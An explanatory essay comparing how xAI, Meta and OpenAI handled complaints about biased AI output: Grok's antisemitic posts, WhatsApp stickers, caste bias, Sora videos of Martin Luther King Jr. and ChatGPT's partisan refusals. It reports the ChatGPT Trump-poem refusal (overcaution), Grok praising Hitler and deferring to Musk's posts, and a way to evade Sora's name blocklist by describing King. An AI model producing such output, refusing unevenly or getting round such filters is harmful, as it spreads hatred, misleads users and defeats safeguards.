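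xAI's changes on 15 July addressed two other problems. Grok 4, released on 9 July, sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering a controversial question, and a more expensive version gave its surname as "Hitler". xAI explained that Grok had no surname, so it had searched the web for one and found the jokes about MechaHitler. xAI instructed Grok to base its answers on "independent analysis" instead of Musk's views and not to rely on outside sources about its own identity, and published both changes.

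xAI may not have kept up its commitment to publish Grok's system prompts. In April 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts for its chat products. Either xAI had stopped publishing Grok's, or he no longer counted what it published.

### Jewish groups and regulators

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, called Grok's output "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic, plain and simple". The ADL had defended Musk earlier in the year, when many other Jewish organisations had not. It urged developers to employ experts on extremist rhetoric and coded language, which is a sensible way to address phrases like "every damn time".

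xAI faced little pressure in the United States. The Forward's *How Grok’s Nazi escapade perfectly captured our antisemitic moment* observes that politicians were largely silent and advertisers stayed. The ADL called for an advertising boycott in 2022, but in 2025 the Federal Trade Commission was trying to ban organised boycotts of social media platforms. The Forward adds that Jewish organisations wanted to work with the White House on other matters, such as campus protests. Many had already left X, so they had less to withdraw. Tesla, another of Musk's companies, began putting Grok in new cars on the day of the apology.

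Turkey restricted access to Grok, and Poland complained to the European Commission. A Commission spokesman called the matter "extremely serious" and said EU law obliges X to assess and reduce such risks, according to Anadolu Agency's *DOSYA* (2026). The Commission later ordered X to keep its records on Grok, partly because of concerns about Holocaust denial, according to Digital Watch's *xAI issues apology over Grok’s offensive posts*.

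The most serious legal case concerns a later post. In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", a common claim among Holocaust deniers. Two days later the post was still up and had a million views, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. Grok then posted that its reply had been wrong and gave the historical evidence, but X added no explanation. When AP reporters asked Grok about Auschwitz that Friday, its answers appeared accurate.

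Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and the Paris prosecutor added the post to an existing investigation of X. Police searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. In May the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation that covers denial of crimes against humanity through Grok, sexual images and data offences, and asked judges to place Musk and his companies under formal investigation (Hendrix, 2026, *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*). X denies any wrongdoing, and Musk called the search a "political attack". Prosecutors have said they will analyse how Grok works, which could give the public better evidence about its instructions than xAI's own summaries.

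### The ADL's test of six chatbots

Between August and October 2025, after xAI had announced its repairs, the ADL tested how Grok and five other models handled antisemitic and extremist material. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats on 37 topics, assessed by both people and AI systems. Tom's Guide reported that Grok came last with 21 points out of 100 and Claude first with 80, with ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek in between. Grok did especially badly in longer conversations and with images and documents.

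The long conversations are the most relevant to July, when Grok had followed hostile threads instead of challenging them. But the index measures how well a model recognises and counters antisemitic material, not how often it produces any. There was no score from before July, so the test can't show whether the repair helped. The index also covers anti-Zionist content, as The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* reports. People, including Jews, disagree about when opposition to Zionism is antisemitic, and a model could lose points for not sharing the ADL's view. That is unlikely to explain a 59-point gap, but it makes the exact ranking less reliable than one based only on Holocaust denial and stereotypes.

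By November 2026, Grok was criticising Elon Musk for associating with a Nazi on X, according to *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026). A single reply of this kind is weak evidence of improvement, because Grok had also condemned Nazism "unequivocally" on the evening of 8 July 2025, hours after praising Hitler.

### Whether calling it a fault was enough

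xAI's explanation is partly convincing. The company had nothing to gain from praise of Hitler and stopped it within a day. The old instructions also give a plausible reason why Grok's posts became so much worse on 8 July.

But they can't explain the antisemitic output outside those 16 hours. Grok had questioned the Holocaust's death toll in May. On Sunday 6 July, at least 23 hours before the update went live, a user asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and Grok answered "Jewish executives", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The Auschwitz post came four months after xAI removed the old code. The incidents may have different causes, but together they suggest that Grok repeated antisemitic claims fairly readily and that the update made this much worse.

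When xAI called the instructions "deprecated", it also left out why it had written them. Someone at the company had once wanted a chatbot that was not afraid to offend "politically correct" people. The instructions may have returned by accident, but xAI didn't say whether they had been acceptable when they were in use. The incident in which Grok gave its surname as "Hitler" was much closer to a simple fault, because no instruction had told Grok to offend anyone and the fix addressed the cause.

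The permission that xAI kept can reasonably be defended, because some accurate statements offend people and a chatbot that avoids them all is less useful, as Gemini's refusals in 2024 had shown. But xAI gave Grok special permission for only one kind of unwelcome claim. When Grok gave an accurate answer about right-wing violence that Musk disliked, he promised to change the chatbot.

To test how the changes affected ordinary political answers, the New York Times asked Grok 41 questions under different system prompts that xAI had used, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. The questions came from NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. With the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, it falsely answered that the left was associated with more violent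 incidents. By 11 July the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, though it still leaned left on social issues such as abortion. A business version without these instructions gave more neutral answers.

The reporters could test only the prompts they had, so their results may not match everything Grok did on X, and they didn't test for antisemitism. But the false answer about violence appeared under a prompt that xAI had written deliberately, without the old code. The prompt made Grok less accurate on a question where Musk had demanded a different answer, so the default was at fault even if the permission to be politically incorrect played no part in the posts about Jews. xAI could have tested whether it did by running Grok with that permission but without the old instructions. It could then have published how often Grok still produced antisemitic replies,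 but its apology gave only the conclusion of its tests.

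## Palestinians, mixed-race couples and Dalits in AI output

Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people within days of the first viral posts, and xAI stopped Grok's public replies on the evening it posted the worst of them. Both faults made international news. Three lesser-known complaints, about how AI products depict Palestinians, mixed-race couples and Dalits, give a rough test of whether companies respond similarly to comparable faults when the people affected have less access to the press and politicians.

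### Guns in WhatsApp stickers

In the autumn of 2023, Meta gave some WhatsApp users a tool that generates cartoon stickers from typed prompts. At the start of November, the Guardian found that "Palestine", "Palestinian" and "Muslim boy Palestinian" produced images of boys with guns. "Israeli boy" produced children playing football and reading, according to Arab News' *WhatsApp’s sticker creator generates image of armed child for prompts including ‘Palestine’* (2023). NDTV's *WhatsApp's AI Shows Palestinian Children With Guns And Israelis With Books* reports that several users got the same result from the Palestinian prompts.

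The prompts "Muslim boy Palestinian" and "Israeli boy" are not strictly comparable, because only the first mentions a religion. However, the prompt "Palestine" alone produced an image of an armed boy, although it mentions neither a religion nor a child.

The tool was already known for violent pictures. OECD's *Meta's AI Sticker Tool Generates Offensive and Inappropriate Content Across Platforms* (2023) lists a 4 October report about a sticker of Mickey Mouse holding a machine gun. In that case, the filters had let through an image that users wanted to make. Nobody who typed "Palestine" had asked for a gun, and a filter that only checks requests can't catch a gun that the model adds.

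The association probably came from the training data, but war coverage alone doesn't explain the difference, because photographs of Israel include plenty of soldiers too. Instagram's translation feature had a similar fault. In tests that 404 Media described, an Arabic phrase translated correctly on its own, but adding the word "Palestinian" made "terrorist" appear in the English.

Meta told the Guardian that it knew about the stickers and was addressing the problem. A spokesperson, Kevin McAlister, told The Verge that the company would "continue to improve these features as they evolve", according to AIPressRoom's *WhatsApp’s sticker AI is adding guns to prompts for Palestinian children*, a repost of The Verge's story. Meta responded almost immediately after publication, but an unnamed source said that some of its own workers had already flagged and escalated the problem with prompts about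 the war. Meta's delay should be measured from those internal reports, but their date isn't public. Nobody seems to have published a later test, so people outside Meta can't tell when, or whether, the stickers stopped showing guns.

Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published a letter to Meta about Instagram's treatment of Palestinian content, including reports that it had labelled the Palestinian flag emoji "potentially offensive". The Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, counts the stickers among several "technical glitches" at Meta that all went against Palestinians. Several such faults are harder to explain as accidents than one. Meta may test this material less carefully, but it is also possible that more people were looking for such faults during a war.

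### An Asian man and a white wife

Five months later, the reporter Mia Sato tried dozens of times to get Meta's image generator on Instagram to draw an Asian person with a white partner or friend. Her prompts included "Asian man and white wife" and "Asian woman and Caucasian husband", but she got the pair she had asked for only once, she reported in *Meta’s AI image generator can’t imagine an Asian man with a white woman* (The Verge, 3 April 2024). A tool that drew such pairs correctly half the time would have about a 1 in 670,000 chance of succeeding at most once in 24 independent tries.

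Sato also noticed defaults that she hadn't set out to test. The tool always showed "Asian women" as young, whereas several of the Asian men were old. It usually made the women light-skinned and East Asian, and it sometimes added traditional clothes that she hadn't mentioned.

CNN's tests the next day showed that the problem was not limited to images of Asians. Thorbecke reports in *Meta’s AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples* that a request for a Black woman with a white husband produced Black couples, and that the tool refused the prompt "interracial couple". She cites census figures showing that about 19% of married opposite-sex couples in the United States were interracial in 2022.

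The tool may have been copying the first person's race onto the second. Sato's prompt "Asian woman with Black friend" produced two Asian women, and Thorbecke's request for a Black woman with an Asian friend produced two Black women. In every failed prompt the two reporters describe that includes a white person, the white person comes second. A few prompts beginning with "white woman and Asian husband" would have tested this explanation. If it is right, the tool had a general weakness in keeping two descriptions apart. The failures then had little to do with interracial couples in particular, though they still left an Asian man unable to make a picture of himself with his white wife.

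Sato reports in The Verge's *AI-generated Asians were briefly unavailable on Instagram* (2024) that she tried again on 4 April and got an error message, even for simple prompts such as "Asian woman smiling", "Latino man in suit" and "African American man in suit". Forty minutes after she asked Meta why, the company had not answered, but the simple prompts worked again. "Asian man and white woman" still produced two Asian people.

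Meta never explained the errors, so they may have been a coincidence. If the company blocked those words on purpose, it briefly made the product worse for the people who had been complaining. Sato doesn't mention trying "white man in suit", which would have shown whether prompts for white people still worked.

Meta replied to CNN with a link to a blog post on reducing bias from the previous September, about three months before it released the image generator. The tool later improved, and on 10 April it could draw "Asian man with Caucasian wife" and similar pairs, according to NextShark's *Meta’s AI finally imagines an Asian man and a white woman together* (2024). It still failed when the prompt mentioned a family or a child, and it was unreliable for "Asian man and Caucasian woman on wedding day". Sato had published that wedding prompt a week earlier, so Meta had not simply patched the prompts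 in her article.

NextShark, which covers Asian American news, reported no tests of Black and white couples, and it isn't known whether the improvement extended to them. WIRED later reviewed hundreds of videos from another company's video generator, OpenAI's Sora, and found interracial relationships "tricky to generate", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI's spokesperson told WIRED that the company was researching changes to its training data and to users' prompts.

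### Caste in GPT-5, Sora and their rivals

Caste is a hereditary ranking of people in South Asia, with Brahmins at the top and Dalits, whom higher castes long treated as untouchable, at the bottom. On 1 October 2025, MIT Technology Review published an investigation of caste bias in ChatGPT and Sora. The magazine's Italian version, *OpenAI è molto popolare in India* (Christopher, 2025), notes that India is OpenAI's second-largest market.

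*How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) reports that when researchers gave GPT-5 unfinished sentences, it often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit", and that it overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin" when they asked who is clever. The overall share of stereotyped answers in the magazine's investigation, the design of its Sora test and OpenAI's reply are unconfirmed.

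"Brahmin" as the answer to who is clever is more damning than "Dalit" as the answer to who cleans sewers. Discrimination does push Dalits into cleaning sewers, so a model could give that answer as a description of Indian working life, though a bad one to offer without comment, whereas the "Brahmin" answer has no such defence.

Eight days after the magazine's story, OpenAI released measurements of political bias in its models. GPT-5 showed 30% less than earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). American politicians on both sides were demanding proof of neutrality at the time. The study probably began well before the story appeared, so OpenAI wasn't choosing that week to answer politicians instead of addressing bias against Dalits. But it had already chosen to measure and publicise political bias, and it doesn't seem to have published a comparable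 figure for caste.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the GPT-5 or Sora tests in 2026. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's audit covered Grok, Gemini and Claude instead. None of them gave a Dalit surname to "the most intelligent engineer in the office" or the head of a research lab. When prompted to name someone doing manual scavenging, the removal of human waste by hand, which India has outlawed, Grok answered "Ramesh Valmiki", whose surname is historically tied to communities forced into that work. Gemini and Claude gave other names, but none of the three objected to the prompt.

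The same audit found that when Gemini polished an email from "Rohan Kamble, a Dalit researcher", it deleted the word "Dalit". Grok, which had given the most stereotyped name for the scavenger, was the most likely to keep the word. Training a model to avoid mentioning caste would reduce offensive completions, but it would make this problem worse, because the model would also erase a description that the writer had chosen.

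The audit's evidence is suggestive but limited. It doesn't report the number of runs, and Claude handled the word "Dalit" inconsistently, adding it to one biography and removing it from another. In the audit's comparison of two entrepreneurs, Gemini made Sunita Kamble the founder of a sustainable packaging company and Meena Sharma the founder of a venture-backed health technology firm. Both the first names and surnames differ, and one story about each woman can't show which difference mattered.

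A larger study used pictures. Singh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Categories of Caste*, took 16 Indian names, some linked to high or low castes, some ambiguous and some without a surname. They had Gemini draw the people alone and in every possible pair, in six settings such as eating, praying and working. Sixteen names make 120 pairs, and the researchers used one prompt for individuals and two for pairs in each setting:

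6 × (16 + 2 × 120) = 1,536 images.

They conclude that bias enters the pictures through more than caste categories and surnames. If so, blocking words such as "Dalit" and "Brahmin" won't remove it. They did a close reading of only one image for each combination, so their study can't give a rate of stereotyping that a developer could try to lower.

Singh and colleagues considered testing OpenAI's DALL·E too, but lacked the funds. They give its price as 8 cents an image, compared with 3.9 cents for Gemini, so the full set would have cost about $123. OpenAI could easily afford to run the same audit itself. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues audited the older GPT-4 Turbo for caste and religious bias. They observe that research on such bias has focused on identities familiar in the Global North, such as race and gender. Dalits therefore have fewer published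 measurements to cite when they complain.

### How the responses compare

| | WhatsApp stickers | Mixed-race couples | Caste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meta | Meta | OpenAI |
| Report published | 2–3 November 2023 | 3 April 2024 | 1 October 2025 |
| First response | With publication: aware and addressing it | One day later: a link to an old blog post | Unconfirmed |
| Change that outsiders observed | None confirmed | Simple prompts worked within seven days, others still failed | None confirmed |
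| Similar groups | No tests known | No retest of Black and white couples known | Rivals' models still linked caste to status in 2026 |

The two Meta cases are the easiest to compare because they happened at the same company within five months. Meta acknowledged the problem more clearly in the Palestinian case, but people outside the company verified a repair only in the case of mixed-race couples. Technical difficulty doesn't explain the difference, since software can detect a gun in a cartoon sticker fairly easily, while keeping two people's races distinct in an image may require changing the model. Meta may well have fixed the stickers without anybody checking.

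The caste case fits the suspicion that companies do less for groups with little influence, even in markets they care about. But it is weak evidence, because it involved a different company whose reply is unconfirmed, and because stereotypes in text may take longer to fix than a faulty sticker tool.

### Complaints that never reach a reporter

All three complaints became widely known because journalists wrote about them. Public registers of AI failures also depend on news coverage. AI Incident Database's *Meta AI Image Generator Reportedly Fails to Accurately Represent Interracial Relationships* is based on two reports, both by Sato, and the OECD's monitor automatically collects incidents from news sources. If Sato had not covered the fault, it might not appear in these records.

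This can hide unequal treatment completely. Suppose journalists publicise 20 of every 100 complaints from one group and 2 of every 100 from another. The developer fixes 60% of publicised complaints and 5% of the rest, whoever made them. A researcher who studies only the news stories will find a repair rate of 60% for both groups and conclude that the developer is fair. But the first group gets 16 of its 100 complaints fixed (12 + 4), and the second gets about 6 (1.2 + 4.9). The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is realistic, because access to the press may have most of its effect on which complaints get publicised.

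Press attention also affects what outsiders learn afterwards. The improvement in Meta's images of mixed-race couples is on record because an outlet with Asian American readers checked again. A reporter's questions may also change the product, as Sato suspected when the error messages vanished, so the behaviour she recorded may differ from what other users saw.

Content moderation provides some evidence about less famous complaints. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights organisation, and Utrecht University documented more than 3,500 cases in which Meta suspended accounts, removed posts or made them less visible, according to OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices* (2026). A 7amleh study of moderation since January 2021 has sections on Meta's failure to respond to the organisation and on content that Meta restored without explanation. This suggests that even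 an organised group with thousands of documented cases can struggle to get an answer. Showing that Meta treats Palestinians worse than others would require a matching set of complaints from, say, Israelis, since Meta may ignore most people.

In a fairer test, researchers would look for errors themselves instead of starting from news coverage. They could check for the same kind of error in pictures of a dozen groups, report each one through the product's ordinary feedback form without telling a journalist, and rerun the prompts every month. Meta should not object to this, since it has told reporters that users' feedback helps it improve these tools.

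## Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora videos

Sixteen days after OpenAI released its video app Sora in the autumn of 2025, the company stopped users from making videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and announced this jointly with his estate. The estate got a much clearer response than Palestinians, mixed-race couples or Dalits had received from AI companies. Like the dispute over removed hijabs, this one was about consent, but King was dead, so other people had to object for him.

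### Consent for the living only

Sora turned a typed prompt into a realistic ten-second video with sound, which users could post to a feed like TikTok's. People who wanted to appear in videos recorded their voices and filmed themselves from several angles, then chose who else could use the resulting "cameo". They could withdraw that permission at any time and could see and delete any video they appeared in, including other users' drafts.

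OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (30 September 2025) states that Sora would not generate public figures from text and would block videos of real people who hadn't consented through a cameo. OpenAI also promised "measures to block depictions of public figures" in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). Neither document mentions the dead, but King was a public figure and a real person, so anyone reading the rules literally would have expected Sora to refuse to depict him.

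Sora made the videos anyway, as OpenAI had intended. About a week after the launch, a spokesperson confirmed to PCMag that the company allowed videos of historical figures, according to Android Authority, so it is hard to call the King videos a malfunction. They conflicted with the published rules because OpenAI had left the exception for historical figures out of those rules.

The exception had unclear limits. The Guardian's *Legacies Condensed to AI Slop* (2025) concluded that Sora seemed to count anyone famous and dead as historical. It found no videos of people who had died in the previous two years, such as the actor Matthew Perry, though Queen Elizabeth II, who died in September 2022, appeared often. That would fit a cutoff between her death and Perry's in October 2023. But TechCrunch's tests, retold in All Global News' *you can’t libel the dead*, don't fit any cutoff, because Sora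 would not generate Michael Jackson, who died in 2009, but would generate Robin Williams, who died in 2014.

A simpler explanation for treating the living and the dead differently is legal risk. American libel law protects only the living, and most states restrict the commercial or misleading use of a living person's likeness, while fewer protect a likeness after death. Ashkhen Kazaryan, an expert on technology policy and the First Amendment, told the Guardian that permitting the dead was OpenAI's way of "dipping their toe in the water". If she is right, OpenAI based the default more on the risk of being sued than on any view about who deserves to be asked for consent.

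### What users made

The Sora app was open only by invitation but reached a million downloads in five days. Users made videos of King stealing from a grocery shop, speeding away from the police and acting out racial stereotypes, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). One video showed him making monkey noises during his "I Have a Dream" speech. In others he wrestled Malcolm X, the Black activist who was assassinated three years before King.

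Relatives of several dead public figures had already objected. In the second week of October, Robin Williams's daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, and wrote that "it's NOT what he'd want". Before his death, Williams had taken legal steps to keep others from using his likeness in advertisements or inserting him into films until 2039. Kelly Carlin, daughter of the comedian George Carlin, was getting daily emails about videos of him. Malcolm X's daughter Ilyasah Shabazz called the use of her father's image "deeply disrespectful and hurtful".

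King's daughter Bernice, a lawyer and minister who runs the King Center in Atlanta, supported Zelda Williams in a post: "I concur concerning my father. Please stop." According to *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), she later gave fuller reasons, arguing that many of the videos were "foolishness" that never rose to the level of free speech, that her father had not been an elected official, and that his image was not in the public domain. She added that many states let an estate control a dead person's likeness, in some cases for up to 100 years.

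Her property argument is stronger than her argument about foolishness. Mockery is still speech, and a rule that protected only serious speech would protect little satire. But OpenAI could decline to make the videos whether or not they counted as free speech, just as it could decline to remove a hijab.

### Two statements in October

OpenAI made its first concession on 8 October, after Zelda Williams's post drew wide coverage. A spokesperson cited "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but said that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask the company not to use those figures' likenesses. OpenAI did not define "recently", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025).

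King had been dead for 57 years, and the joint statement that OpenAI and his estate issued late on Thursday 16 October dropped the word "recently". *OpenAI Announces New "Guardrails" for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* (Graves, 2025) reports that the statement acknowledged that "some users" had generated disrespectful depictions. It also announced that, at the estate's request, OpenAI had "paused generations depicting Dr. King as it strengthens guardrails for historical figures". The statement again cited both free speech about historical figures and control of a person's likeness, which in OpenAI's view should "ultimately" belong to the public figure and the family.

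Users can have good reasons to make these videos. A student might want King to read one of his letters aloud, and a satirist might want Abraham Lincoln to comment on a modern election. If every heir could forbid this, the families of dictators could block unflattering videos too. But heirs also have good reasons to object. A realistic video shows a man doing things he never did, more convincingly than a cartoon or an actor would, and his children have to watch it.

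The word "ultimately" seems to put the family first when the two conflict, but Sora's default did the reverse by allowing videos of any dead celebrity until somebody with authority objected. Sora did not allow videos of living people unless they had agreed.

The pause also went further than the complaint because it covered all depictions of King, including respectful ones. The student lost her video just as the people making racist jokes lost theirs. A narrower rule against demeaning videos would have allowed more speech, but OpenAI would have had to judge each video, and its filters had already let the worst ones through.

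### A problem of likeness or of race

A video of King making monkey noises insults Black people in general as well as King. OpenAI's remedy addressed only his likeness, so nothing in the joint statement would have stopped a user from generating a video of a fictional Black preacher making the same noises.

OpenAI had a separate safeguard against hateful videos. Software checked the user's prompt first, then the finished video's frames and a transcript of its sound. Before the launch, OpenAI tested these checks with thousands of prompts designed to defeat them, and they blocked 96.82% of the unsafe videos in its category for extremism and hate. They may have missed a larger share of videos like those of King, because a transcript can omit an animal noise, and the noise is racist only because of who is making it. None of the six categories in the published results covered ridicule of the dead.

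The system card mentions "blocklists", so OpenAI probably enforced the pause partly by adding King's name to one. Users can get around a list of names by describing the person instead, for example as "a Black minister addressing a crowd in Washington in 1963", unless another check recognises his face. Berkeley digital forensics researcher Hany Farid said two months later that OpenAI had "(mostly)" stopped the King videos.

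### Who could opt out

To keep a dead person out of Sora, an "authorised representative" or the estate's owner had to ask OpenAI. The company gave few details about how it handled these requests. There was no formal process in October, according to an anonymous source in The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora*. Quiroz-Gutierrez found it unclear who counted as a public or historical figure and whether families had to apply case by case. Eligibility for the opt-out also kept changing. In December a spokesperson again limited it to the "recently deceased", according to The Star's *AI resurrections of dead celebrities amuse and rankle* (2025).

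King's estate had a route to OpenAI that few families would have if they found a fake video of a dead relative. Operation HOPE, an American charity, reported that its AI Ethics Council had served as "a bridge" between the estate and the company. The council's two chairmen were the charity's founder, John Hope Bryant, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The council described this role as its purpose, and there is nothing improper about using such a contact.

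Henry Ajder, an expert on generative AI, raised the same concern in the BBC's *OpenAI stops 'disrespectful' Martin Luther King Jr deepfakes*. He pointed out that many dead people have no well-known and well-resourced estate to represent them. He wanted to avoid a society in which only the very famous escape a "free-for-all" after death.

The opt-out also gave no role to communities that revere the person depicted. Pope John Paul II, whom Catholics honour as a saint, appeared in AI videos trying to skateboard. If Catholics had found this offensive, it isn't clear whether OpenAI would have accepted a request from the Vatican or his surviving relatives. The problem is harder for older figures, since no one alive could plausibly represent the estate of a medieval saint.

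An estate and a community may also want different things. Axios's reporter noted that families might earn money by licensing a dead relative's likeness for AI videos. King's heirs could in principle approve a commercial video that many Black Americans found degrading, or block one that most of them admired. Giving the estate control may be the best a company can do, because a community has no single representative, but it doesn't settle what is respectful and gives most of the people who revere King no say.

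### Whether comparable figures got the same protection

Under rights-based logic, OpenAI should have protected a dead person out of concern for consent or dignity, before any scandal, and should have protected others in the same position. Both the timing and the scope of the protection can be checked against the record.

OpenAI acted after the publicity each time. It could have acted earlier, since TechCrunch found in tests that by 7 October Sora was already refusing to make videos of some named dead people. The AI ethicist Olivia Gambelin welcomed the King pause but told the BBC that safeguards should have been there from the start, and described the company's approach as "trial and error by firehose". Altman had described a similar approach, warning users to expect "some missteps" that OpenAI would try to fix quickly.

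The treatment of comparable figures was uneven.

| Person depicted | Public objection | Known response from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Luther King Jr. | His daughter and his estate | Announced a pause on all depictions |
| Malcolm X | His daughter | No announcement about him |
| Robin Williams, George Carlin | Their daughters | A general opt-out for the "recently deceased" |
| Michael Jackson, Fred Rogers | Family estates and an actors' union | Restrictions by November |
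| John F. Kennedy, Stephen Hawking | No family complaint reported | Still allowed after the King pause |

Malcolm X is the closest comparison to King because he was a Black activist of the same period, he appeared in some of the same videos, and his daughter made much the same complaint. Robin Williams had an even stronger claim based on consent because he had recorded his wishes. After the pause on King videos, No Film School's *Sora 2 Bans Celebrity Deepfakes After SAG, Bryan Cranston Complaints* listed Williams among the dead celebrities users could apparently still generate.

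This may be partly unfair to OpenAI, because other estates could also opt out without complaining in public, and the company may have granted private requests without announcing them. Williams's and Malcolm X's representatives may never have filed one. The restrictions on videos of Jackson and Rogers also suggest that the protection spread beyond King. But Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI restricted videos of King, Jackson and Rogers only after an outcry from estates and the union, so concern for its reputation seems to explain even these cases better.

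OpenAI gave the owners of fictional characters more control than the families of dead people. After videos such as "Nazi SpongeBob" spread and the Motion Picture Association accused OpenAI of infringement, the company switched to an opt-in system for rights holders a week after the launch. Videos of SpongeBob then required his owner's permission, while videos of King were allowed unless his estate objected. James Grimmelmann, an internet law expert at Cornell, told the Guardian that he expected OpenAI to move to opt-in for the dead as well, because courts would find the existing arrangement "ghoulish". OpenAI had not made that change as of December 2025.

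The actor Bryan Cranston found his voice and likeness in Sora without his consent. On 20 October OpenAI also promised living performers stronger safeguards and agreed to respond "expeditiously" to complaints, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). In Cranston's case OpenAI had failed to enforce an existing rule, so it could fix the problem without conceding a new principle. OpenAI also had more to lose, since talent agencies had begun opting their clients out and United Talent Agency had called the app "exploitation, not innovation".

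Majority preference explains very little here. The videos were popular, and OpenAI cited no evidence that most users wanted fewer of them. Legal caution remains a serious alternative explanation to concern for reputation. American courts had not settled whether Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for users' posts, covers videos that a company's own AI generates. Estates might also have argued that OpenAI encouraged the videos by filling Sora's home page with them. An expert quoted by The Public's Radio described a strategy of allowing such content "unless and until someone complains", which would limit both legal costs and bad publicity.

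### The end of the app

In November 2025 the campaign group Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2, arguing that the company had rushed it out to beat competitors. OpenAI kept it running for another five months. The last set of safety rules for Sora, *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), appeared on 23 March and still didn't mention dead people or estates. The rules let users turn photographs of family and friends into videos if they declared that everyone pictured had consented. A user could not truthfully declare this for a photograph of a dead grandmother, and the rules had no provision for anyone else to consent on her behalf.

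Sora closed on 26 April 2026. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the closure to the amount of computing power the app used, and The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* similarly describes cuts to "side projects" that used too many servers. Complaints about King and other dead people therefore don't seem to have caused the closure. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have announced that it had finished the promised guardrails for historical figures or lifted the pause on King, so the pause apparently lasted until Sora closed.

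Sora may return as a professional film-making tool. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up whose founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead research on Sora. The two sides had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model itself. Film studios are liable for what they release, and some states require an estate's consent before anyone uses a dead person's likeness commercially. The start-up's customers would therefore have a reason to ask King's estate for permission before depicting him, even if the software didn't require it.

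## Accusations of left-wing bias in American chatbots

American conservatives were accusing ChatGPT of left-wing bias within about two months of its release in November 2022. Like the Indian users who objected to its jokes about Hindu deities, they complained of unequal treatment. Politics adds a difficulty because the parties disagree about facts as well as values, so a chatbot that treats two claims equally may give one more credit than it deserves.

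### A poem for Biden but not for Trump

On 1 February 2023 a Twitter user showed that ChatGPT would write a poem about the positive attributes of Joe Biden, then president, but not of Donald Trump. The tweet had 29 million views within two days, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump* (2023). Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it "a serious concern".

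According to *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), ChatGPT refused on the grounds that it did not produce content that was "partisan, biased or political in nature". That reason would also have ruled out its verses praising Biden as "a leader with a heart so true".

Other people got the same result. The managing editor of AllSides, a company that rates the political leanings of news outlets, tried both requests from a new account on 31 January after seeing an earlier tweet, according to AllSides' *Biased AI?*. Researchers at Brookings, a think tank in Washington, still found the difference in mid-April, but when they tried again in early May, ChatGPT wrote about Trump. OpenAI therefore seems to have taken at least ten weeks to correct a fault that was easy to reproduce.

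Some conservatives suspected a deliberate rule. The commentator Alexander Zubatov thought ChatGPT's disclaimers looked "hard coded" by OpenAI's engineers. But insiders told Semafor that OpenAI had never created a rule or any training to make ChatGPT avoid Trump, and that they couldn't explain the refusal. Semafor's reporter suggested that preference training was responsible. Raters had marked down incendiary answers, and online text about Trump is full of insults, so the model may have learned to associate his name with answers that raters would mark down.

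This explanation is plausible, and a larger paired-prompt test could have checked it. A tester would request poems about a dozen politicians who attract similar abuse, half from each party. If ChatGPT also refused to praise the Democrats, the abuse would explain the refusals better than party would.

### The rules OpenAI gave its raters

OpenAI replied on 16 February 2023 with *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* The company wrote that the people who rate ChatGPT's answers must not favour any political group, and that biases which emerge anyway are "bugs, not features". It also published part of its guidance for those raters.

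The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules for answering culture war queries* reproduces OpenAI's rules for how ChatGPT should handle political topics. On a controversial topic, ChatGPT should offer to describe what different people and movements think, and should not side with a party or judge a group to be good or bad. If a user asks for an argument for a position, it should normally write one, unless the position is inflammatory or dangerous, such as support for genocide or slavery. OpenAI's example was an argument for using more fossil fuels, which ChatGPT should provide "without qualifiers". Conservative outlets had complained that ChatGPT refused this request.

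Kopytoff (2023) notes in *'I can't answer that'* that the guidance was dated July 2022 and updated in December. Both dates are earlier than the viral tweet, which supports OpenAI's claim that the favouritism was a bug. But the public saw only part of the guidance, and only after the complaints. A rule against favouritism also doesn't explain why most of the faults people noticed went against one side.

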